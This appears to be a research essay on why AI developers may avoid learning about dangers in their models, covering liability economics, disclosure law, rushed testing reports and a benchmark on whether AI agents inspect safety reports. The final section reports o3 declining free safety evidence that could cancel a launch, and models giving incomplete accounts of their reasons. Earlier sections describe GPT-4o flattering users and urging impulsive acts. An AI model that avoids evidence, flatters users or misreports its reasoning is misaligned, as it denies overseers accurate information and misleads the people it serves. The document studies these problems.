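The earlier calculations counted a test's gains and losses for society. But the developer usually decides whether to run the test, and it may pay for only a small part of the harm its model does. The test's private value is its worth to the developer, and its social value is its worth to everyone affected, including the developer. If the private value is low and a bad result could lead to lawsuits, the developer may gain by refusing even a free test that would greatly benefit other people.

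### The developer's calculation and society's

Suppose the developer in the release example collects all the benefits of a safe model but pays only 5% of the losses from a dangerous one. Its own payoffs are then:

| Decision | Payoff if the model is safe | Payoff if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 100 | −100 |
| Release with safeguards | 70 | −5 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 |

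With a 0.1 probability of danger and no test, the developer's expected values are:

- Unrestricted release: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 80
- Release with safeguards: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × (−5) = 62.5
- Holding back: 0

The developer therefore releases the model without restrictions, which has an expected value of −110 for society.

Under the 98% test, the model has a 0.098 probability of being dangerous and flagged, and a 0.09 probability of being safe and flagged. It has a 0.81 probability of being safe and passing, and a 0.002 probability of being dangerous and passing. The developer's best choice is to release with safeguards after a flag and without restrictions after a pass.

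| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, then safeguards | 0.09 × 70 − 0.098 × 5 = 5.8 | 0.09 × 70 − 0.098 × 100 = −3.5 |
| Pass, then unrestricted release | 0.81 × 100 − 0.002 × 100 = 80.8 | 0.81 × 100 − 0.002 × 2,000 = 77 |
| Total with the test | 86.6 | 73.5 |
| Total without the test | 80 | −110 |
| Value of the test | 6.6 | 183.5 |

The test's social value here is much higher than the 24 calculated for it earlier, and also higher than the EVPI of 37. Those figures are for a decision-maker who acts for society and would use safeguards if it had no test. Here the test also stops the developer from making a reckless choice.

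Suppose that having a positive result on file costs the developer an extra amount P, for example in later lawsuits. The probability of a positive result is 0.188, so the expected penalty is 0.188 × P. The developer gains from the test only if this is less than 6.6, or P is below about 35. If the penalty is higher, the developer does better to decline a free test, and society loses 183.5. A penalty of 35 is less than 2% of the harm from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions.

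A penalty deters testing less if the developer can avoid it by acting on the result. If the developer faces the penalty only for releasing a flagged model, it can hold the model back instead. The test is then still worth 80.8 − 80 = 0.8, however large the penalty. That is too little to justify an expensive test, but the developer has no reason to refuse a free one. The penalty deters testing more when the model has already been on sale for a year and a bad result would show that it had been hurting people all along.

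The gap between private and social value also depends on the share of the losses that the developer pays:

| Share of losses the developer pays | Choice without a test | Private value | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Unrestricted release | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Unrestricted release | 6.6 | 183.5 |
| 10% | Unrestricted release | 15.9 | 183.5 |
| 20% | Safeguards | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| 100% | Safeguards | 24 | 24 |

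At 1%, the developer would release the model without restrictions even after a flag, so the test helps nobody. Above about 14%, the developer uses safeguards without a test, and the gap between the private and social value of testing nearly disappears. At 20%, the private value is slightly higher. The test lets the developer drop safeguards from models that pass, which slightly raises expected harm, and the developer counts only a fifth of that increase.

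### How a test result becomes evidence

In most American lawsuits over accidental harm, the victim has to prove negligence. This means showing that the company owed the victim a duty of care, failed in that duty and thereby caused the damage. Courts generally limit liability to harm that the company could reasonably have foreseen. A test result that reveals the danger shows that the company foresaw it, and may also help to prove what caused the injury. The victim's lawyers can often obtain the result through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other.

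Judges and scholars often describe reasonable care with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand: a company should take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Wagner applied this reasoning to safety research in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), arguing that a company should usually spend something to find out how likely a serious harm is. In the release example, the 98% test prevents 186.2 of expected harm and gives up 2.7 in benefits. A court that applied the formula accurately would therefore find the developer negligent for skipping a test that cost less than 183.5.

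If the developer expected such a ruling and expected to pay in full, it would have little reason to stay ignorant. But a court may judge the company's care by what it knew instead of what it should have found out. Wagner cites the economist Steven Shavell, who concluded that in that case companies gather too little information and may refuse it even when it is very cheap.

Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, identifies two conditions under which the threat of liability is most likely to discourage research: victims are unlikely to trace their injuries to the product unless the manufacturer studies it, and the law comes close to holding manufacturers liable only for risks they actually knew about. Dana was writing about nanotechnology, where both conditions seemed plausible.

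The release example illustrates the first condition. Suppose the developer pays 5% of the losses because only one victim in twenty can prove a case. If a flag on file raised that share to one in two, the private value of the test would fall from 6.6 to 2.2. The developer would still run the test if it were free, but would not pay 3 for it.

Knowledge can also increase the amount a company pays. Courts sometimes punish especially bad conduct by adding punitive damages to the victim's compensation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that a developer may face punitive damages if it releases a model despite knowing of a highly significant risk. Ramakrishnan argues that any duty to compensate victims gives developers some reason not to investigate or disclose harm. This is a particular concern in AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover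 what their models might do.

#### The 6D effect

Fear of lawsuits can also make a company more careful. In a 2023 LessWrong post, the AI researcher Stephen Casper described what he called the 6D effect, short for "duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangers". An employee who emails managers about a danger creates a document that a victim's lawyers may later find. The managers can no longer say that nobody told them, so one email may push them to investigate or fix the problem.

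One reply is that managers who understand this will discourage such emails. They can ask staff to raise dangers only in conversation, or arrange the work so that nobody looks for dangers. Wagner quotes a 1987 newspaper report that companies were learning which documents never to create.

Once an employee has sent a warning, managers usually gain by acting on it, because getting rid of the document risks worse trouble. Before anyone has written a warning, though, managers may gain by preventing one. The 6D effect therefore gives companies a reason to deal with dangers that staff have documented, but it may also make them less willing to search for new ones.

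#### Wilful blindness

Some laws punish only people who knew a particular fact, which seems to reward anyone who avoids learning it. American courts respond with the doctrine of wilful blindness. In the best-known case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the defendant had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He said he had known about the compartment but not the drugs. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true, and deliberately avoids confirming it, is as guilty as one who knows.

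In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer would be at risk if its staff reported that a model could probably help make a biological weapon and managers cancelled the test to avoid recording the answer. A developer that had no particular suspicion and never ran the test would probably fall outside the doctrine, though a court could still find it negligent.

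### Why chemical makers chose ignorance

Wagner mainly discusses products that may cause cancer or other illness years after exposure. To win a case, a victim needs scientific research showing that the product can cause the illness, and the manufacturer is usually in the best position to do that research. If the manufacturer does none, the victim normally can't prove the case, but if it finds a danger, its research may supply the missing evidence. Wagner calls these effects "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge".

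Thorough testing doesn't reliably protect a manufacturer either. Some courts excuse a company whose research matched the best scientific knowledge of the time, but others do not, and victims often have some choice about where to sue. Even in a court that allows this defence, a jury might decide that the research fell slightly short. The company then loses the defence, and the victim can use the research against it.

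Courts also recognise a duty to test products, but this duty is of limited use to victims who can't prove what caused their illness, and they may lack that proof precisely because the company didn't test.

Science can't settle every question about a product's safety, partly because researchers can't ethically give people suspected poisons. Wagner separates these questions from the ones ordinary testing could answer. One or two laboratory tests can provide a basic screening. Yet in 1984, the US National Research Council found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce. Scientists could make at least a partial health assessment for only about a tenth of them. They could do so for more than 90% of drugs and pesticides, for which the law generally required tests.

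These figures show that companies often don't test unless they have to, but they don't show that fear of lawsuits is the reason. A full cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the 1990s, and customers rarely paid more for a product because its maker had tested it. The manufacturer also had more to lose from a bad result than to gain from a good one. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, explains that a clean study rules out only certain harms under certain conditions, whereas evidence that a product causes cancer in animals damages its prospects even if nobody knows whether it does the same in humans. Tests for dangerous capabilities in AI have a similar imbalance.

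In Wagner's own data on 43 chemicals, the number of published court cases correlated strongly (0.94) with the number of studies of disease in exposed people. This suggests that research leads to lawsuits, but the evidence is inconclusive because lawsuits can also prompt research. Wagner found no similar relationship between court cases and long-term animal studies, which manufacturers can more easily carry out before selling a product.

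Internal documents give clearer evidence in the case of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that A.H. Robins sold in the 1970s. The director of scientific development wrote that the company lacked adequate animal data on the device's long-term safety. Another employee said that after almost three years on the market, it was time to study how conditions in the womb affected the Shield. A California court later found "substantial evidence of a conscious decision" not to test the device before or during its sale.

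Avoiding tests did not save Robins, which filed for bankruptcy in 1985 because of the claims against it. Its staff had complained about missing tests, and those complaints became evidence of the decision not to test. According to a Kansas court ruling that Wagner quotes, Robins had commissioned some studies but dropped or concealed them when the results were unfavourable. The court cited this conduct, along with the burning of hundreds of documents, in support of punitive damages.

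### Who could have foreseen what an AI model did

Harm from an AI model may be hard to predict, which is a different problem from the difficulty of tracing a cancer to a chemical. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that this weakens the usual legal test, in which courts ask what an ordinary, reasonable person would have expected. People are fairly good at predicting each other because they share a biology and many experiences, but they apply the same instincts to AI systems, which often fail in ways no person would.

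In one of Rane's examples, researchers built a system that recognised photographs of wolves very well. They then studied how it reached its answers and found that it was recognising snow, which appeared in the background of most wolf photographs in its training data. A user who saw only its correct answers would have had no reason to expect it to mistake another animal in the snow for a wolf.

An AI system's creators are in the best position to foresee harm if they spend the time and money, but they currently have the least incentive to do so. If a developer doesn't investigate, the harm may look unforeseeable to everyone, including a court. Developers may also try to shift responsibility to users. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla failed to convince the jury that the driver should have been paying attention and should have intervened when its Autopilot system made a mistake.

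Rane wants courts to judge how responsibly each party acted, given what it could have known about the system. This would reduce the advantage of ignorance, but a court would still have to decide which tests a responsible developer would have run. That is easier for dangers that other developers already test for than for behaviour nobody has seen before.

Ramakrishnan adds that a developer can be negligent even if science offers no way to predict or prevent a particular fault, because releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. On this view, a developer can't excuse a release merely by showing that no test would have found that fault.

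### When the right to stay silent leads to more testing

Forcing companies to publish bad results may not solve the problem, because a company that must reveal whatever it finds has less reason to look. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this trade-off.

In the model, each company sells a different product that may harm its customers. A company doesn't know how harmful its product is, but it can pay to find out and can prove the result to customers. Customers know how harmful products are on average, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or has no result. The model compares a rule under which companies must disclose what they learn with one under which they may stay silent.

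At first, companies are not liable for harm. If h is the harm customers expect from the product, the company's profit π(h) falls as h rises, because fewer people buy. Under mandatory disclosure, learning the truth is worth:

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

A company's average profit is higher when customers know the true harm than when they assume the average harm, because the company can adjust its price to what it learns.

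When disclosure is voluntary, the company reveals a result only if it is better than what customers infer from silence. Learning the truth is then worth more, both because the company can hide bad news and because it sells less if it hasn't tested, as customers suspect it may be hiding something.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each product has 100 potential customers, who value it at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100. The product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be harmless or to do 40 in harm to each buyer. If customers expect harm h, the company's maximum profit is (100 − h)² ÷ 4. The maximum is 2,500 if they know the product is harmless, 900 if they know it is harmful, and 1,600 if they expect the average harm of 20.

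With mandatory disclosure, a company that tests expects to make (2,500 + 900) ÷ 2 = 1,700, which is only 100 more than it makes without testing. If a test costs 120, no company runs one. With voluntary disclosure, every company tests. Customers therefore take silence to mean that the product is harmful, and a company that skipped the test would make 900 instead of 1,700, so the test is worth 800 to each company.

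The table gives the average benefit to society per product, after subtracting harm and the cost of testing:

| Who can test, and at what cost | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All companies, for 120 | 2,400 | 2,430 |
| Half of the companies, for 120 | 2,400 | 2,390 |
| All companies, for 300 | 2,400 | 2,250 |

In the first row, the right to stay silent makes society better off because it leads companies to produce information that customers can use. In the second row, customers can't tell companies that hide bad results from companies that can't test, so they buy too much of the harmful products and too little of the untested ones. In the third row, companies spend more on testing than the information is worth to society. Polinsky and Shavell likewise conclude that either rule can be better, and they found no simple condition for telling which.

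#### How liability changes the result

The conclusions are the same under a negligence rule. In the model, companies make their products with exactly the care that courts require, so they don't have to pay for the harm that remains. Customers bear that harm, so they still want to know how large it is.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't care how dangerous the product is. A bad test result therefore doesn't reduce sales, so the two disclosure rules are equivalent. The company still gains from learning how dangerous the product is, because it can set a price that covers the compensation it will have to pay. If careful use makes the product safer, the company may want to publish a bad result, because customers who take precautions reduce the compensation it owes.

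This result depends on full compensation for harm, which could be impossible after the worst AI accidents. The economic model also covers only harm to customers, but a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought the developer's AI. Customers have less reason to care about such harm, so their suspicion of a developer that discloses no test results puts less pressure on it to test.

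#### The contrast with Shavell's earlier model

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is less favourable to silence. In its model, voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and mandatory disclosure is better for society when the seller has the information. Buyers may need the right to stay silent, because otherwise they might not look for information that makes their purchase more valuable.

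Both models imply that people look harder when they can keep bad news to themselves. They differ on whether the extra effort is wasteful. A company usually can't capture all the benefit its customers get from better information, so under mandatory disclosure it will probably test too little. Polinsky and Shavell show that the right to stay silent can offset this shortfall. The third row of the example shows the excessive testing described in the 1994 paper.

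An AI developer is a seller, so the 1994 result favours requiring it to disclose. But if fear of disclosure is the main reason it doesn't test, requiring disclosure could leave everyone with less information. A rule that also required the tests would avoid this problem, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge, provided regulators knew which tests to require. Choosing the right tests is difficult even for simple products. For example, American rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

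### Where the case for ignorance weakens

The argument so far assumes that a developer faces consequences mainly for the problems it knows about. In practice, several factors can make ignorance harmful to the developer too, though some of them also make bad results more damaging.

#### Insolvency

A company can't pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might do $200 billion in damage. It could pay only 2.5% of that loss, even if every victim won in court. The developer can choose among three levels of safety spending:

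| Spending | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected payment under strict liability | Expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Moving from the first level to the second costs $40 million and saves the developer only $25 million, although it saves society $1 billion. A developer that considered only its expected payments would stop at the first level. If the extra $40 million would have paid for tests, the limit on what the developer can pay has made it less willing to run them.

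Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can work better than strict liability here. Under negligence, a company owes nothing if it took reasonable care, and good testing may persuade a jury that it did. The company's lawyers can therefore argue for more testing as protection against bankruptcy, which they can't do under strict liability.

#### Reputation and customers

A lawsuit can damage a company's reputation as well as cost it money. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several studies, which found that the risk to reputation deterred companies more than the sums they lost in court. But bad results can damage a reputation as well as missing tests can. A developer may fear a headline about a leaked warning more than one about a test it never ran, especially if the public doesn't know the test existed.

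Customers penalise silence only if they notice it. Wagner found that buyers of ordinary chemical products tended to assume the products were safe. Silence from AI developers can be easier to notice because many of them publish system cards. A regular reader can see when a familiar test is missing from a new card, but not when a developer has never run the test.

#### Staff

A large company may be unable to stay ignorant even if its managers want to. Employees use the models every day, notice faults and write to each other about them. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in created the kind of record Casper described.

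#### Liability for not testing

The most direct risk is that a court treats the missing test as negligence. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame on ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan reports that in one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. These are allegations, but they show how victims can build a case on tests a developer didn't run.

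Not testing can hurt a company even if its product turns out to be safe. The manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had done few safety studies, which contributed to early verdicts against the company. Later research indicated that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if ever. Better evidence at the start might have helped the company defend itself.

The release example shows how large such a risk would have to be to make testing worthwhile. Suppose the penalty for having a positive result on file is 100, well above the 35 at which the developer starts to refuse the test. The expected penalty from testing is then 0.188 × 100 = 18.8, which is 12.2 more than the test is worth to the developer. Without a test, the developer releases a dangerous model with probability 0.1. If a court would charge it an extra 122 for harm it had never tested for, testing and not testing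 would be equally good, and any higher charge would make testing the better choice. An extra charge of 122 is only about 6% of the harm from an unrestricted release.

A clean result may also help in court. If a pass saved the developer 5 in later legal costs, the test would be worth another 0.812 × 5 = 4.1 to the developer. It would then start refusing to test at a penalty of about 57 instead of about 35.

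These incentives work only if victims can identify the developer. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers leaves more evidence than a chemical that causes cancer decades later, but the evidence may not identify the model. When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, for example, it didn't know whose model was responsible.

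## Evidence that people, companies and AI models avoid looking

A developer may test for a danger even if it could gain from not knowing about it. If it publishes no test result, it may have run out of time, never thought of the danger, or kept the result private. The clearest evidence of deliberate ignorance comes from experiments on individuals, because researchers can offer people free information and count how many turn it down.

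### People who choose not to know

The best-known of these experiments comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). It used a dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, decides how much money two people get and the other participant has no say. There were two versions, whose payoffs Spiekermann (2013) sets out in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*:

| Dictator's choice | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
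|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, receiver $1 | Dictator $6, receiver $5 |
| B | Dictator $5, receiver $5 | Dictator $5, receiver $1 |

When dictators knew that interests conflicted, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the receiver would get four more. Other dictators knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a free button to find out which one they were playing, but 44% never did. Of those, 86% chose A. Among the dictators in this second group whose interests conflicted with the receiver's, only 37% chose B.

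The information is valuable to anyone who cares about the receiver. Without it, either choice gives the receiver $3 on average. A dictator who looks and then picks the fairer option always gives the receiver $5, and earns only 50 cents less on average than one who always picks A. The information is worth nothing to a purely selfish dictator. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

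But some dictators may not have bothered to click, or may have wanted their money sooner. People also tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, which could make not clicking feel more acceptable. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences by making each dictator open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the receiver's payoffs. The experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that hid the payoffs, and all of them then chose A. Where interests conflicted, dictators chose fairly 78% of the time when they knew the payoffs from the start and 22% of the time when they had to choose whether to look. These percentages are imprecise because the study had only 54 participants, about half of whom were receivers.

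Later research found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The difference in the 2007 experiment was 37 points.

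These people chose not to know, but their reasons are less certain. The meta-analysis found evidence that people wanted an excuse that let them keep a good opinion of themselves. Spiekermann describes another possibility, that some people sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain of the consequences.

A developer's decision differs from these games because tests are rarely free, the stakes are far above a few dollars, and several people usually share the decision. The experiments make it plausible that a manager would avoid an unwelcome result, but they can't show how often managers do.

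### Hurried tests

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported, citing three anonymous employees, that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, according to Ayag's summary of the story for the news site Rappler. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff. The company had arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

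This looks like haste, since a company that wanted to stay ignorant would have had little reason to pay for those evaluators. But the early party suggests that managers either expected a good result or had already settled on the release date. If they had settled on the date, the tests could have changed only how OpenAI released the model.

Similar complaints followed in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. Sources attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the approach "reckless",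 according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

A shorter test period isn't necessarily a mistake. In the release example, even the 98% test isn't worthwhile for society if it delays the release by more than about four months, so six months would be too long. City AM also reports a more serious allegation from some researchers at OpenAI, that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. If managers knew that the shortened tests would miss such dangers and could easily have improved the tests, this would be deliberate ignorance. The pressure to release models quickly, described in the reports, could also explain the weaker tests.

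A short deadline can serve the same purpose as cancelling a test. A manager who doesn't want to see a bad result can allow three days for a test that needs three weeks, and nobody outside the company could tell this from ordinary impatience.

### A fault that OpenAI had no release test for

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

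OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did a trial of the update with a small number of users. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

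The user trial was a poor test for this fault because people often like being flattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update has a 20% prior probability of being sycophantic, and that users prefer the updated model to the existing one for 90% of sycophantic updates but only 60% of sound ones. A good trial result then raises the probability of sycophancy to about 27%. OpenAI also thinks a similar signal helped cause the fault, since it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training.

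The missing test appears to have been an oversight, but not an entirely innocent one, because staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had made this work part of the release process. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone left the test out for fear of the result, but a company explaining a public failure would rather admit to an oversight than to deliberately avoiding a test.

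OpenAI's decision to overrule the testers was a different kind of mistake, because it had looked and received a warning but gave more weight to numbers that measured something else. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let behavioural faults block a launch, even when testers' judgement was the only evidence. Its decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how the model reported its work, is consistent with that promise.

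### Results that developers don't publish

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results from nine large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857.

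The researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), they counted a result only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion on a topic such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that the developer had tested the model. A result for one model did not count for its other sizes or versions, so a company that published a thorough report on the largest of ten related models would score one out of ten. The total includes 116 research models and 741 models intended for products.

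The count measures what companies disclosed, not whether they tested their models internally, as Baptista states in the French version of the Reuters story, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. DeepSeek says in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* criticizes DeepSeek for doing no documented safety testing before it published the weights of its V3.2 model. Both statements could be true if the company ran tests but did not publish a record of them.

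Outsiders also test Chinese models. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

When companies publish results this rarely, the absence of results is very weak evidence that a model wasn't tested. Suppose the nine companies had tested half of their 857 models. They would then have published results for about 7% of the models they tested, and a model without published results would have a 48% chance of having been tested, barely below the original 50%. For a developer that publishes results for 90% of the models it tests, the absence of results would lower the chance from 50% to about 9%. A missing system card is therefore much stronger evidence that a model wasn't tested if the company normally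 publishes one.

Companies may also stay silent because nobody requires them to publish. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. This might lead them to test less as well as publish less, but the SemiAnalysis count can't distinguish less testing from less publishing.

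#### American developers

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, and nobody else seems to have counted their releases in the same way. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. Counting every minor version would probably reveal releases without safety reports at these companies too. OpenAI said in 2025 that it describes its safety tests in system cards for "big new launches", and it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year.

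The closest substitute is a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) were substantially ahead of a second group, made up of two American companies (xAI and Meta) and three Chinese ones (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud). The second group had major gaps in what it disclosed about its risk assessments.

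The same index criticised Anthropic for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest round of risk assessment. Such a trial is slow and expensive because it measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, so leaving one out is weak evidence of deliberate ignorance.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decision.

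### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an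 outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing, although talking to METR was part of the job. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

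Balesni reported being criticised for talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

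OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Neither account describes a company refusing to run a test. METR had already published its findings in August, so dismissing people in October could not have kept OpenAI or the public from learning them. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for passing on information or giving unwelcome advice, which would be serious but different from deliberate ignorance.

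The dismissals could still leave OpenAI knowing less. Employees who fear for their jobs may stop reporting problems, whether or not the company had good grounds to dismiss their colleagues. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, which is evidence against this.

### AI models that decide whether to look

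Developers increasingly use AI agents to do safety research, including choosing and running tests. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) examined whether models look for evidence of danger when they don't have to.

The study's benchmark, SAFE, puts a model in charge of launching an AI system, such as one that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first. The model can launch immediately or first inspect a safety report. If it inspects, it learns of a problem and chooses whether to halt, proceed or fix part of it. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a cancelled launch earns nothing.

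The 900 scenarios cover five fields and vary the chance of a problem, its severity, the cost of looking and how the prompt describes the evidence. Tafveez ran each scenario five times with each of four models. When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

The severity of past problems had the largest effect on how often the models inspected. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of runs when past problems had been negligible and in 89% when they had been severe. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% had much less effect, increasing inspection by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Sonnet and 13 for o3.

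The weak response to probability may be less of a mistake than it seems. If a problem is certain to make the launch fail, inspecting is worth 150 points multiplied by the chance of a problem, or 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. The study charged 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for a report. A model that maximizes points should therefore buy the report at any of these amounts when the chance is 70%, but only at 0 or 10 points when the chance is 10%. If the problem is negligible, the report is worth nothing at any probability. An ideal policy would therefore respond strongly to probability in the severe scenarios and hardly at all in the negligible ones, a difference that isn't visible in the overall averages.

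#### Cost or unwelcome duties

Another experiment with 50 scenarios tested why models decline to look. In some versions, a model that found a problem had to fix it before launch, and the prompt warned that this might delay or cancel the project. The table shows the share of runs in which each model looked.

| Terms for looking | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with no duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
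| Free, with a duty to fix problems and a risk of delay or cancellation | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| Costs 60 points, with no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |

The consequences of looking were the main deterrent. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the warning about delay or cancellation, o3's rate of looking rose back to 86% and Sonnet's to 96%. When looking meant losing 60 points, adding a duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus more likely to look, possibly because it made the inspection seem like a normal part of the procedure. Tafveez included scenarios in which models had tended not to look, so these percentages don't represent the benchmark as a whole.

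Tafveez concludes that the models generally did not avoid evidence because of the duties it would create. This seems right for three of them, but o3 turned down free information in 60% of runs when a finding might have prevented the launch. That fits the definition of deliberate ignorance, and it resembles the position of a company that loses money by having a bad result on file. However, o3 did not behave this way consistently, since in the main benchmark it became more likely to request a report when the request itself could trigger a review and cancellation.

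None of the models' explanations mentioned a wish not to know. For almost every model that declined to look, the stated reason was that the cost outweighed the benefit. Another AI model sorted these explanations, checking for strategic ignorance first. It applied that label only to explanations that described not knowing as useful in itself, which a model could easily omit.

Some explanations were also incomplete. Tafveez took borderline cases in which a model had declined to look through background records, and changed the prompt to say that the records might contain a safety report. This reversed the decision in 48% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the change. Sonnet made the opposite error when the chance of a problem rose. It nearly always mentioned the increase but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

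Once the models had looked, they usually responded well, halting in 88% to 100% of cases where a finding called for it. Their main weakness in this study was failing to look, so an evaluation that gives a model the bad news and checks its reaction would miss the problem.

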